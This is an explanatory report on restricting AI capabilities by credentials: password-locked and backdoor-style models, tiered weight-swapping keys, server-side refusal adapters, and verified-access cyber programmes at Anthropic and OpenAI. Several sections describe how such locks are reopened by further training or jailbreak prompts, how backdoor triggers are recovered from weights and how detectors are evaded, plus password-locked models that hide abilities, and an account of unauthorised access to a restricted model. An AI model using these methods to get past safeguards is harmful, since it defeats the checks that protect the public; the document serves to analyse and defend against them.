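Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors in places known to be secure. This works against a stranger who forges an attestation, but not against a licensed customer, whose processor is on the approved list and in his own building. Someone other than the customer has to guard the machine, or at least inspect it. AWS manages the servers it installs for Claude, which should help, although the customer still houses them.

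Protected hardware seems good enough to stop a customer who would edit a file but wouldn't physically tamper with a server. A vendor that couldn't accept a leak of its permissive model should keep that model on its own servers.

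## Passwords and keys built into the model

A licence no longer restrains an attacker who has copied the decrypted weights. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the check into the weights, so that a stolen or openly published copy stays restricted until someone supplies a secret. The secret can be a password in the prompt or instructions for rearranging the weights.

### Training a model to recognise a password

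In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to withhold medical advice unless the prompt contained a password. They borrowed the technique from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker makes a model behave badly when the prompt contains a trigger phrase and normally otherwise. In SudoLM, the model's owner plants the backdoor, and the password is the trigger.

The password consists of ten tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes as single units. The researchers drew them at random from the model's vocabulary, which produced nonsense in a mixture of languages and alphabets. Llama 2, one of the models they used, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each random token carries log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits of entropy. The full password carries about 150 bits, far too many for anyone to guess it.

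The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other:

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Password and a medical question | Detailed advice | Refusal |
| Medical question alone | Refusal | Detailed advice |
| Any other question | Detailed answer | Refusal |

For each pair, training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

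loss = −log σ( β log [f(A | x) / f₀(A | x)] − β log [f(R | x) / f₀(R | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, A is the preferred answer and R is the rejected one. The model gives an answer with probability f, which was f₀ before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

At the start, f and f₀ are equal, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the prompt is a medical question without the password, and training has made the refusal 20 times more likely and the advice 20 times less likely. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.44. When the password is present, A and R swap places in the loss, so training favours the advice instead. After thousands of such examples, whether the model refuses or gives the advice depends on the password.

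The password has to go in the system prompt, the instructions that a company's software places before the user's message. When the researchers trained a model with the password in the user's message instead, the model treated the password as foreign text and offered to decipher it.

### What SudoLM's results measure

For the medical test, Liu and colleagues used about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum where patients ask doctors questions, and held out a fifth for testing. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, reached 99.67% precision and 100% recall, meaning that 99.67% of the detailed answers it gave were ones it should have given, and that it gave all the detailed answers it should have. The lock slightly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.2 to 63.9 with the password.

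An issuer would mainly want to know how often the model answers a restricted question without the password. Neither score gives that rate directly, because both include ordinary questions that anyone may ask, but it can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. In the medical test, Llama 3 answered about 0.5% of restricted questions without the password.

A second test gave a much worse result. The researchers taught the models facts about 200 invented authors, then locked the facts about 20 of them. Llama 3's precision was still 98.88%, close to its earlier score, because correct answers to the 3,600 ordinary questions hid most of the failures on the 400 restricted ones. The scores imply that, without the password, Llama 3 gave detailed answers to about 43 of the restricted questions (11%), the smaller Llama 2 model to about 69 (17%), and the larger Llama 2 model to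 about five.

Liu and colleagues also tested guessing. They tried ten wrong passwords at each of three lengths (five, ten and twenty tokens), and every model refused every restricted question. They concluded that SudoLM requires an exact match. (It is hard to see why a model that answers 11% of these questions with no password should answer none with a wrong one, unless strings of nonsense make it more cautious.)

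Thirty random guesses can show that the model doesn't unlock for just any gibberish, but not that it needs all ten tokens, because none of the guesses was nearly right. Work on other backdoors gives some reason to doubt that it needs them all. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour. According to *TokenScanner* (2026), most fragments and near neighbours of a trigger worked in backdoored add-ons for image generators. Those triggers were different from a string of ten random tokens, so SudoLM may well be stricter. But if half its password were enough, the entropy would drop from 150 bits to 75.

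The guessing test also doesn't cover attackers who have the weights. Instead of guessing the password, they can try to restore the locked answers by training the model further, or look for traces of the password in the weights.

### Further training can reopen the lock

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built password locks into models to see whether a safety tester could open them and discover the abilities a model was hiding. The models solved programming and maths problems as well as they could when given the password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model.

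Further training on a few good examples often unlocked the model. Training on one kind of problem also tended to unlock others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Further training worked less well when good examples were scarce.

The locked abilities stay in the model's weights, unencrypted, and the model is only trained not to use them without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't test SudoLM, which refuses instead of imitating a weaker model, but El Feghali and colleagues argue that it has the same weakness. That seems likely, because other researchers have repeatedly removed ordinary trained refusals with a small amount of further training.

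Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't retrain it, unless the provider sells retraining as a service, but they can still try to write prompts that get past the lock. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) attacked password-locked models with prompts designed to defeat refusals. Between 12% and 97% of the attempts got past the lock without the password, depending on the model, the locked subject and the attack. They used their own version of a password lock, so these figures don't apply directly to SudoLM.

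He and colleagues also found that one lock could damage another. They locked a model's maths ability and then its ability to query databases. After the second lock, the model should still have scored zero in maths without the password, but it scored 0.35, compared with 0.40 before they locked anything.

### Finding a trigger in the weights

An attacker might prefer to recover the password itself, since he could then use the model as an authorised customer does. Most research on this comes from defenders, who want to check a downloaded model for backdoors before they run it.

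Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers by comparing a model's weights before and after the training that installed the backdoor, without running the suspect model. In one example, a model correctly named the capital of Peru, but agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary and put "ledger" first. It found one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small models.

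If an attacker found one token of a SudoLM password but not its position, the password would still have about 138 bits of entropy. A better method might reveal all ten tokens, leaving the attacker to find only their order. Ten different tokens have about 3.6 million possible orders, or about 22 bits of entropy.

This is an early result from a single researcher. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters, and the backdoors were artificial. Somebody who knows the detector can also train a model to evade it. Khilar did this with eight models, and the detector failed on all of them while the backdoors worked as well as before. Some parts of the weights still pointed to the trigger, so a different detector might have found it.

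Other reports are also mixed. Khilar describes an earlier method that requires running the model and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the idea behind the Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner, which relies on the model to output its trigger when it generates text freely. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) offers scanning tools for deciding which models to examine more closely, with no guarantee that they will recover a trigger.

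Khilar's comparison requires both the original model and the locked one, so a vendor that adds a password to a public model such as Llama is more exposed to it than one that has kept its original weights private.

Khilar summarises cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor trigger that no practical inspection of the weights would reveal. These proofs concern weights built specifically to hide a trigger, whereas SudoLM learns its password from examples. Even if the password were perfectly hidden, an attacker could still try to restore the locked abilities by training the model further.

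### A key that rearranges the weights

In El Feghali and colleagues' Tiered Language Models, the key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges a small component in one layer with a component of the same kind in another. Authorised users make these swaps before running the model, while the public runs it with the weights unchanged.

The larger of their two models has 650 million parameters. Its key swaps five pairs of attention heads, which pick out the earlier words that matter for the next one, and 2,742 pairs of single neurons. Together these components hold about 5% of the parameters. The developer trains the model in two stages:

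1. **Both arrangements learn from ordinary text.** Only the rearranged model adjusts the swappable 5%, so the public model learns to rely on the other 95%.
2. **The rearranged model learns the restricted material.** The developer freezes the 95% and trains only the swappable part, with a penalty if the public model's answers change.

The first stage takes about 5% more compute if the developer trains the rearranged version at every twentieth step. The public version also needs about 6% more steps to reach the quality of an ordinary model. A developer can't add the lock to a finished model, because the swaps would badly damage it. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the parameters in an existing model with 8 billion, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

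The number of possible keys is enormous. If the model has N components of one kind and the key makes k swaps among them, there are

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!)

possible keys. Two swaps among six components give 720 / (2 × 4 × 2) = 45. For the smaller model, with 180 million parameters, picking out one key among all the possibilities takes about 48,000 bits. Nobody could search that many keys, but an attacker might find a shortcut.

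The researchers looked for shortcuts in the smaller model, which had memorised 400 invented biographies that it could recite only with the key. They tried three attacks:

- **Further training.** They gave a pretend attacker half the biographies and trained the public version on them. After 100 passes through the material, it still couldn't produce a single correct answer about the other half.
- **Part of the key.** They applied random selections of the correct swaps, 100 for each fraction of the key. The model recalled almost nothing until it had more than 90% of them.
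- **Traces in the weights.** They tried to pick out the swapped components by the size of their weights. Their detector reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 54%.

The training result is less reassuring than it looks because the test used invented facts, which are unrelated to one another. Learning that Alice is a doctor doesn't reveal what Bob earns. El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result with the earlier one from Greenblatt and colleagues, but the two tests aren't comparable, because Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked abilities such as programming, which carry over from one problem to the next. A fairer test would lock a skill and measure whether an attacker can restore it with less effort than it takes to teach the skill to a model that never had it.

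The partial-key result is better evidence. An employee who leaked half the list would give away almost nothing. Once more than 90% of the swaps are correct, however, recall rises with the share of correct swaps, so an attacker who had got that far could tell whether he was getting closer to the full key. With HMAC, by contrast, a key with one wrong bit works no better than a random one.

The researchers made detection easier by giving the detector the number of components to pick. Slightly more than half its picks were correct, much better than chance when the key covers only about 5% of the parameters. It could not identify which components were paired, which an attacker would also need to know. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack could use these traces to narrow the search, and state that they have no cryptographic proof of security.

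In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed a small set of important weights from a model and used the missing values as the key. Without those values, a model that sorted pictures into 100 categories was right 1.02% of the time, about as often as random guessing. This method may suit a company that wants a stolen copy to be useless, but not one that wants the public to use its model with some safeguards on. The researchers tested it on models that classify pictures and text, not on chatbots.

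### Locks that depend on the server

In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) gave a model separate passwords for general questions, programming and maths. The model learns to answer when the right password is present and to print a block message when it isn't. Software on the server also scrambles the model's internal numbers just before they become words, and unscrambles them only for an authorised request. The software derives a new scramble for every request, using HMAC and a secret on the server.

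Khan's models gave useful answers to between 91% and 96% of prompts with the right password, and to up to 10% with a password for another role. An error rate of 10% would be unacceptable in an ordinary password verifier. The models were small, with about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the main benchmarks had 20 questions each. The scrambling also slowed the models by about 40%.

The scheme offers no protection on a customer's own machine, because the owner can remove the scrambling software. Khan acknowledges this, calling K-OTG "access control, not cryptographic secrecy". In normal use, the server answers an unauthorised request with the block message, without running the model. Ordinary server software therefore controls access, and the password trained into the model adds little protection.

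Locket, by He and colleagues, uses refusal adapters instead of a password. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights, under 2% of the model's size, that makes the model refuse one subject. The provider identifies the customer in its usual way, then attaches an adapter for each subject the customer hasn't paid for. Attaching an adapter takes about a second at the start of a session.

The locked models refused every ordinary question on a locked subject, and hostile prompts got past the lock in at most 5% of attempts. Their performance on other subjects fell by no more than 7%. The subjects were harmless, such as maths and summarising. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". A 5% failure rate may be acceptable for a paid maths feature, but it would be high for help with dangerous biology.

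Locket works only on the provider's servers, because the underlying model has all its abilities and anyone who held the weights could run it without the adapters.

### How these keys perform as credentials

If the vendor with 2,000 deployments ships every customer the same SudoLM-style model with the same password, a single leak compromises every deployment, and nobody can trace the leak. A log might record that someone used the password, but not whether that person was entitled to. The weights contain no list of customers and no clock, so the password never expires.

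To cancel the password, the vendor has to choose a new one, train the model to accept it instead of the old one, and replace all 2,000 copies. A customer who keeps the old file can use the old password indefinitely. If the vendor had published the weights, it couldn't replace the copies at all. Liu and colleagues list SudoLM's single fixed password and its restriction to two levels of access as limitations, and they warn that a leaked password could be misused.

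The vendor could train a separate copy of the model for each customer, each with its own password. A leaked password would then identify the customer and open only that customer's copy. But the vendor would have to train, test and store 2,000 versions, and repeat the work for every update.

Tiered models have much the same problem. El Feghali and colleagues built one with three keys, each of which unlocked its own level and every level below it. That gives three groups of users different rights, but everyone in a group still shares a key. A developer couldn't give 2,000 customers separate keys, because each key needs its own 5% of the parameters, so a model could hold at most 20. The developer also has to choose the keys before training the model, so replacing one means retraining from scratch.

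| Scheme | What the user needs | What someone with the weights can do | How the issuer cuts off one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | Ten tokens in the system prompt | Probably restore the locked answers by further training | Retrain the model and replace every copy |
| Tiered Language Models | A list of swaps | Nothing that the published tests found, but there is no proof | Train a new model |
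| K-OTG | A password for the role | Remove the scrambling software | Change the role's password and retrain, unless the server supplies it |
| Locket | A recognised account | Leave the refusal adapters off | Change one record on the server |

A password in the model can still be useful on the provider's own servers, as a switch that customers never see. The server checks the customer's account and, if the customer is approved, adds the password to the system prompt. The provider can then run one model for everybody, instead of one for the public and another for approved users. It must delete the password from anything a customer types, and keep it from leaking through prompts and logs. The account is then the real credential, and the provider can cancel it without changing the model.

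For weights that anyone can download, tiered models look more promising than passwords, but the evidence comes from two very small models with harmless secrets. Until larger ones have been thoroughly attacked, a developer would do better to leave a dangerous ability out of the published weights and offer it in a separate model on its own servers. El Feghali and colleagues object that running several versions is costly and that it doesn't help organisations that have to run their models in-house for privacy. Both objections are fair, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model the same day, while it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

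## Granting the unlock to a verified account

A provider can unlock a hosted model for an account by recording an entitlement on its server. The security tester had such an entitlement, which let him or her use GPT‑5.5 with fewer restrictions. An outsider can't derive the entitlement from an account name, so he has to get into an approved account or get his own approved.

### From application to request

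Suppose a bank employs twelve people to attack its own systems and find weaknesses. The bank wants them to use a hosted model with fewer cyber restrictions.

1. The bank's administrator applies from the bank's existing account and explains which restrictions get in the team's way.
2. The provider checks the administrator's passport and the bank's registration number.
3. A reviewer compares the bank's evidence with the provider's requirements and approves a scope.
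4. The provider's server stores the account, the scope, the models it covers, the maximum number of users and an expiry date.
5. The administrator assigns the permission to the twelve people.
6. At each request, the server confirms the login, finds the record and applies the safeguards that the record specifies.

In step 6, the server should lift a safeguard only if the login is valid and the record is current and lists both the person and the model. If any condition fails, the model can still answer with its public safeguards on, so an impostor gets only what an ordinary account would have given him.

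The provider can revoke the bank's unlock by changing one field, which restores the ordinary safeguards from the bank's next request. The administrator can revoke it for a single employee by removing that person's name.

An attacker can steal an approved user's login, apply under a false identity, or persuade an approved user to send requests for him. He can also bribe the provider's staff, as Fahd did at AT&T. How secure an entitlement is therefore depends heavily on how the provider approves people and how well it detects misuse afterwards.

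### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the programme would have three levels of access instead of one. The expansion also absorbed Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had given selected organisations its Mythos models, the ones it considers most capable of cyberattacks. The details below come from Anthropic's help page as of early December.

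| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
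| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

An individual shows a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

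A fraudster could meet these requirements only by registering a company a year ahead and finding two qualified accomplices. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps an honest firm that forgot a document but also allows a dishonest one about 52 attempts a year. Reviewers should see an applicant's earlier attempts alongside the new one.

On most of Anthropic's products, restrictions are lifted only when an administrator assigns the approved access to a role or to a workspace, a separate area within the company's account. The default workspace can't be chosen. In the two higher tiers, every administrator counts towards the limit on users. If an organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. The smaller Team plans can't divide access, so approval unlocks the model for everyone in the organisation.

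Anthropic lifts only cyber safeguards through this programme and keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier. A firm that wants to use the access for clients needs a second approval, and its clients may not prompt the model themselves.

Some security requirements rely on the applicant's own statement. Organisations in the higher tiers must attest that they run background checks and control their employees' devices. Anthropic's software enforces other requirements, such as those for API key settings, by keeping a workspace inactive until it complies.

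### Fifty trials at each level

Anthropic tested the access tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that each require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model attempted each challenge five times at each tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results.

| Access | Trials the safeguards blocked | Trials the model completed |
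|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the model succeeds 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68% it achieves in 50 trials under Red Team Access. The 67.6% must come from a different number of trials, because 67.6% of 50 is 33.8. With only 50 trials, the true rate under Red Team Access could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because the trials cover just ten challenges. But the remaining safeguards didn't hinder the model in these trials, because they never blocked it.

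The four successes under Defense Access are harder to interpret. That tier doesn't cover offensive operations, yet the model completed every trial that the safeguards failed to stop. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, someone who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. But if all four successes came from one easy challenge, the safeguards may work well on the other nine.

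In OpenAI's test of GPT‑5.6 Sol, removing the screening around the model barely helped, because the model itself refused. By contrast, Opus 5.5 seems to have been restricted mostly by classifiers, at least on these tasks, so Anthropic could lift the restriction by changing a record instead of training a second model. The two companies used different tests, though, and a model that rarely refuses by itself depends more on its classifiers.

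Anthropic's test shows that the tiers behave differently on offensive tasks. Anthropic warns that Defense Access will sometimes interrupt honest defensive work, but the test didn't measure how often this happens. It also didn't measure whether the company approves the right people.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few partner organisations. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI added the Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers in August and now calls the programme Daybreak Access.

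The safeguards an approved customer can lift depend on both the model and the tier. This is a selection from OpenAI's list at the end of November 2026.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
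| GPT‑6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception covers a Blue user whose organisation also has Red approval. OpenAI introduced it in late November. Before then, Astra's standard safeguards applied to all Blue users. Because the entitlement is tied to particular models, someone OpenAI trusted with last year's model doesn't automatically get the same freedom with a more dangerous one.

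Users also have to turn Daybreak on. It is off by default in OpenAI's coding app, and programmers choose a tier with a setting in each request. With earlier models, a program that omitted the setting got the highest tier available to it. Starting with GPT‑6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards instead. This is safer because a programmer who forgets the setting now gets an unnecessary refusal, when before he might have run a permissive model without noticing.

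Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also disables password sign-in and email recovery on their accounts. An attacker who breaks into a user's email therefore can't use it to reset the login, but a user who loses every key may lose the account permanently.

### The case for checking the user

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Since prompts don't show who is asking, Wybitul proposes sorting answers into categories and setting a different check for each. In his example from biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, laboratory protocols for gene editing require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

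Wybitul argues that if the provider asks for verification only where the model would otherwise refuse, an honest user can ignore the offer and be no worse off. Asking for it where the model now answers freely does burden users, but he argues that the burden may be small. He estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. An identity check costs less than $2 per user.

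The first half of this argument assumes that the provider won't tighten the restrictions on the public version once professionals can have them lifted. That assumption may be wrong. Anthropic describes the safeguards on its generally available models as "conservative" and says they "block most cyber work".

### The trilemma

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) states the argument as a theorem. It gives every possible answer two values between 0 and 1, one for how much the answer helps a legitimate user and one for how much it helps an attacker. The paper's example is a request to analyse a software flaw, but the numbers here are invented to show the calculation.

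| Answer | Value to a legitimate tester | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on reducing the risk | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of the cause | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Complete working attack | 1 | 0.95 |

Let q be the average value that the provider wants legitimate users to get. The provider can choose between answers at random, so it looks for the mixture that reaches q with the least average value to attackers. Γ(q) is the paper's notation for that minimum. For q = 0.9, the best mixture is to give the explanation a third of the time and the working attack two-thirds of the time. Legitimate users then get an average value of 0.7/3 + 2/3 = 0.9, and attackers get 0.35/3 + 2 × 0.95/3 = 0.75, so Γ(0.9) = 0.75.

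Suppose an attacker sends exactly what a legitimate tester would send, including the same stated purpose and the same answers to follow-up questions. The provider can't tell them apart, so it must give both the same mixture of responses. If that mixture is worth at least 0.9 to the tester, it is worth at least 0.75 to the attacker. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the attacker can copy those answers too. Splitting the work across many sessions doesn't lower the attacker's total either, because the minimums for each session add up.

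The result is a trilemma. A provider can't combine useful answers, a reliable limit on help to attackers below Γ(q), and open access, meaning access without a credential. It can have any two:

- useful answers and open access, if it accepts that attackers get at least Γ(q);
- a reliable limit and open access, if it refuses everyone;
- useful answers and a reliable limit, if it demands a sufficiently good credential.

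The theorem's two main assumptions are that every useful answer to the request has some malicious use and that attackers can copy everything the provider sees. If they can copy it only imperfectly, the minimum falls by at most the statistical distance between their behaviour and a legitimate user's. The theorem doesn't cover published weights, which people can modify themselves.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so any disagreement has to be about whether they hold. The paper cites an experiment in which attackers beat most of twelve recent defences more than 90% of the time after studying them, and a spying campaign in which the attackers falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation. This is good evidence that skilled attackers can copy a great deal. But the theorem is about the best attacker, and many attackers are careless. A classifier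 that catches only the careless ones is consistent with the theorem and may still prevent a lot of harm.

For some requests, the minimum may also be acceptable. In the invented example, a provider satisfied with q = 0.4 could give everyone the advice on reducing the risk, and attackers would gain only 0.1.

### What a credential has to predict

A credential helps if legitimate users are much more likely to have it than attackers are. Suppose 90% of legitimate testers and 10% of attackers have one. The provider gives the complete attack to anyone with a credential and refuses everyone else. Testers then get an average value of 0.9, as before, but the attackers' average falls from 0.75 to 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

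The paper measures the difference with a number d, which in this example is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Any provider that wants to hold attackers to an average of β must satisfy

β + d + η ≥ Γ(q)

where η measures how imperfectly attackers copy everything apart from the credential. With perfect copying, η is 0. To keep β at 0.05 when Γ(q) is 0.75, d must be at least 0.7. Someone shown equal numbers of legitimate users and attackers would then be able to tell them apart from the credential alone (1 + 0.7)/2 = 85% of the time.

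Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success. If 90% of testers and 20% of attackers have credentials, d is exactly 0.7, but the provider's simple rule gives attackers 0.19, nearly four times the target. Reducing the help attackers get to zero is harder still, because enough legitimate users must have a credential that no attacker ever gets, and a single stolen login violates that requirement.

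The credential also has to give evidence of how the person will use the answer. Checking a name doesn't do this, because a criminal with a genuine passport would pass. The bank's written authorisation to test particular systems next week should be better evidence, as should proof that the model is running in a sealed test network containing only the bank's machines.

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context* doesn't estimate d for Anthropic's or OpenAI's programme. An estimate would have to include stolen and shared logins, fake applicants, and approved users who later misuse their access. The providers could count the cases they catch, but d also depends on the ones they miss.

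### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on one anonymous source and on documentation that its reporters had seen.

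*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group then guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

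An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. In that statement, Anthropic didn't confirm whether anyone had got in, how they had done it or what they had used the model for.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the guess resembles the old unlock calculators, because the group worked out something hidden from a pattern that wasn't secret. But the group also needed the contractor's access. A server that checked whether the contractor was allowed to use this model should have rejected the group's request, even if they knew where the model was. A provider can test for this by logging in as a contractor and requesting every model the contractor isn't supposed to have.

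David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable. Anthropic had chosen about 40 companies, but he expected that thousands of people inside them could use the model. Even if each approved person has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing or losing their access in a year, the chance that at least one of 2,000 people does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. For 75 people it is about 7%, and for 25 people about 2.5%, which is a good reason for Anthropic's limits on the higher tiers. But those limits apply to each organisation, so the risk rises as Anthropic approves more organisations.

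### Privacy

A provider that verifies its users can link a user's passport to everything they ask. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging systems that protect users' identities. Unlocked requests may be especially sensitive, since a security team's prompts can describe unpatched vulnerabilities in its employer's systems.

In June 2026, Anthropic began storing customers' prompts to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days as a security measure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary when viewed one at a time. Some regulated companies accepted this reasoning but still couldn't use the models, because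 their rules restricted where they could store confidential material.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a partial solution, entered public beta in November. The customer keeps the data in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that software run by the cloud company scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds something, the customer gets an alert with details. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the conversations behind it. The alerts contain no prompts or answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

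This should work well when someone has stolen a customer's login, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because only the customer can read the evidence against them. Anthropic could still cut them off, but it would have to act on an alert without being able to examine the evidence behind it.

Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations in the Cyber Verification Program use the new arrangement once it leaves beta. Independent researchers will probably still have to trust Anthropic with their data, because the arrangement is for organisations.

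### Independent researchers

Neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tier. An independent researcher can join Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, which cover analysing malware and checking whether a vulnerability is real. But if her work is developing exploits and reporting them to the software's makers, she has to join or start an organisation. Under Anthropic's rules for small firms, she would need a second certified tester and a company that is at least a year old.

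The companies have a reasonable case for favouring applicants from organisations. An organisation has a registration, a reputation and other employees who might notice misuse, while a lone applicant has little apart from an identity document. But approval then partly depends on how established applicants are, so a dishonest employee at a large firm may pass more easily than an honest researcher working alone.

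Some certificates aren't available in every country, so Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime. Manual approval would admit more legitimate researchers but also give reviewers more discretion, which an impostor could exploit.

### The provider's power to choose

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that can't get access has to compete with firms that can.

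Both companies keep broad discretion over access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and says that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also sells security tools, so it may be judging applications from its competitors. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a foreign power company could need US approval to test its own grid with the model.

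Some of this discretion is hard to avoid. A provider has to be able to cut off a suspected attacker at once, and if it published every detail of how it reviews applications, impostors would know what to prepare. It could still tell rejected applicants which requirement they failed and let someone outside the approval team hear appeals. If it suspects an established customer, it could restore the public safeguards immediately and have a second person review the case within a few days, so that a mistaken suspension doesn't last for months.

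## Protecting the issuing key and the credentials in use

Entitlements depend on a signing key too. Once the bank's tester has logged in, the provider's login server usually gives her software a token, a short signed statement of who she is and what she may do. The servers that run the model accept the token, so she doesn't have to log in again for every request. Someone who steals the signing key can forge a token for any account without going through passport checks or hardware logins.

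*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for the standards body NIST, advises US government agencies and their cloud suppliers on protecting issuing keys. Most of its advice also applies to a company that issues credentials for lifting an AI model's safety restrictions.

### Creating the key and splitting the backup

The vendor with 2,000 deployments should generate its signing key pair inside an HSM, which releases only the public key. The licensing server sends the HSM a hash and gets back a signature, so an employee who copies the server's entire disk doesn't get the private key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require an HSM for government systems in the highest risk category. For the middle category, they also accept protected areas inside ordinary processors, the kind of hardware that the TEE.fail attack defeated.

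An HSM can fail or be destroyed in a fire, so the vendor needs a backup of the issuing key. If one person holds the backup, that person can misuse or lose it. The usual solution is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a secret into, say, five shares, any three of which can recover it.

Suppose the secret is 42, and all sums keep only the remainder after dividing by 97. The vendor picks two random numbers, here 15 and 8, and gives holder number x the value

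share(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x²

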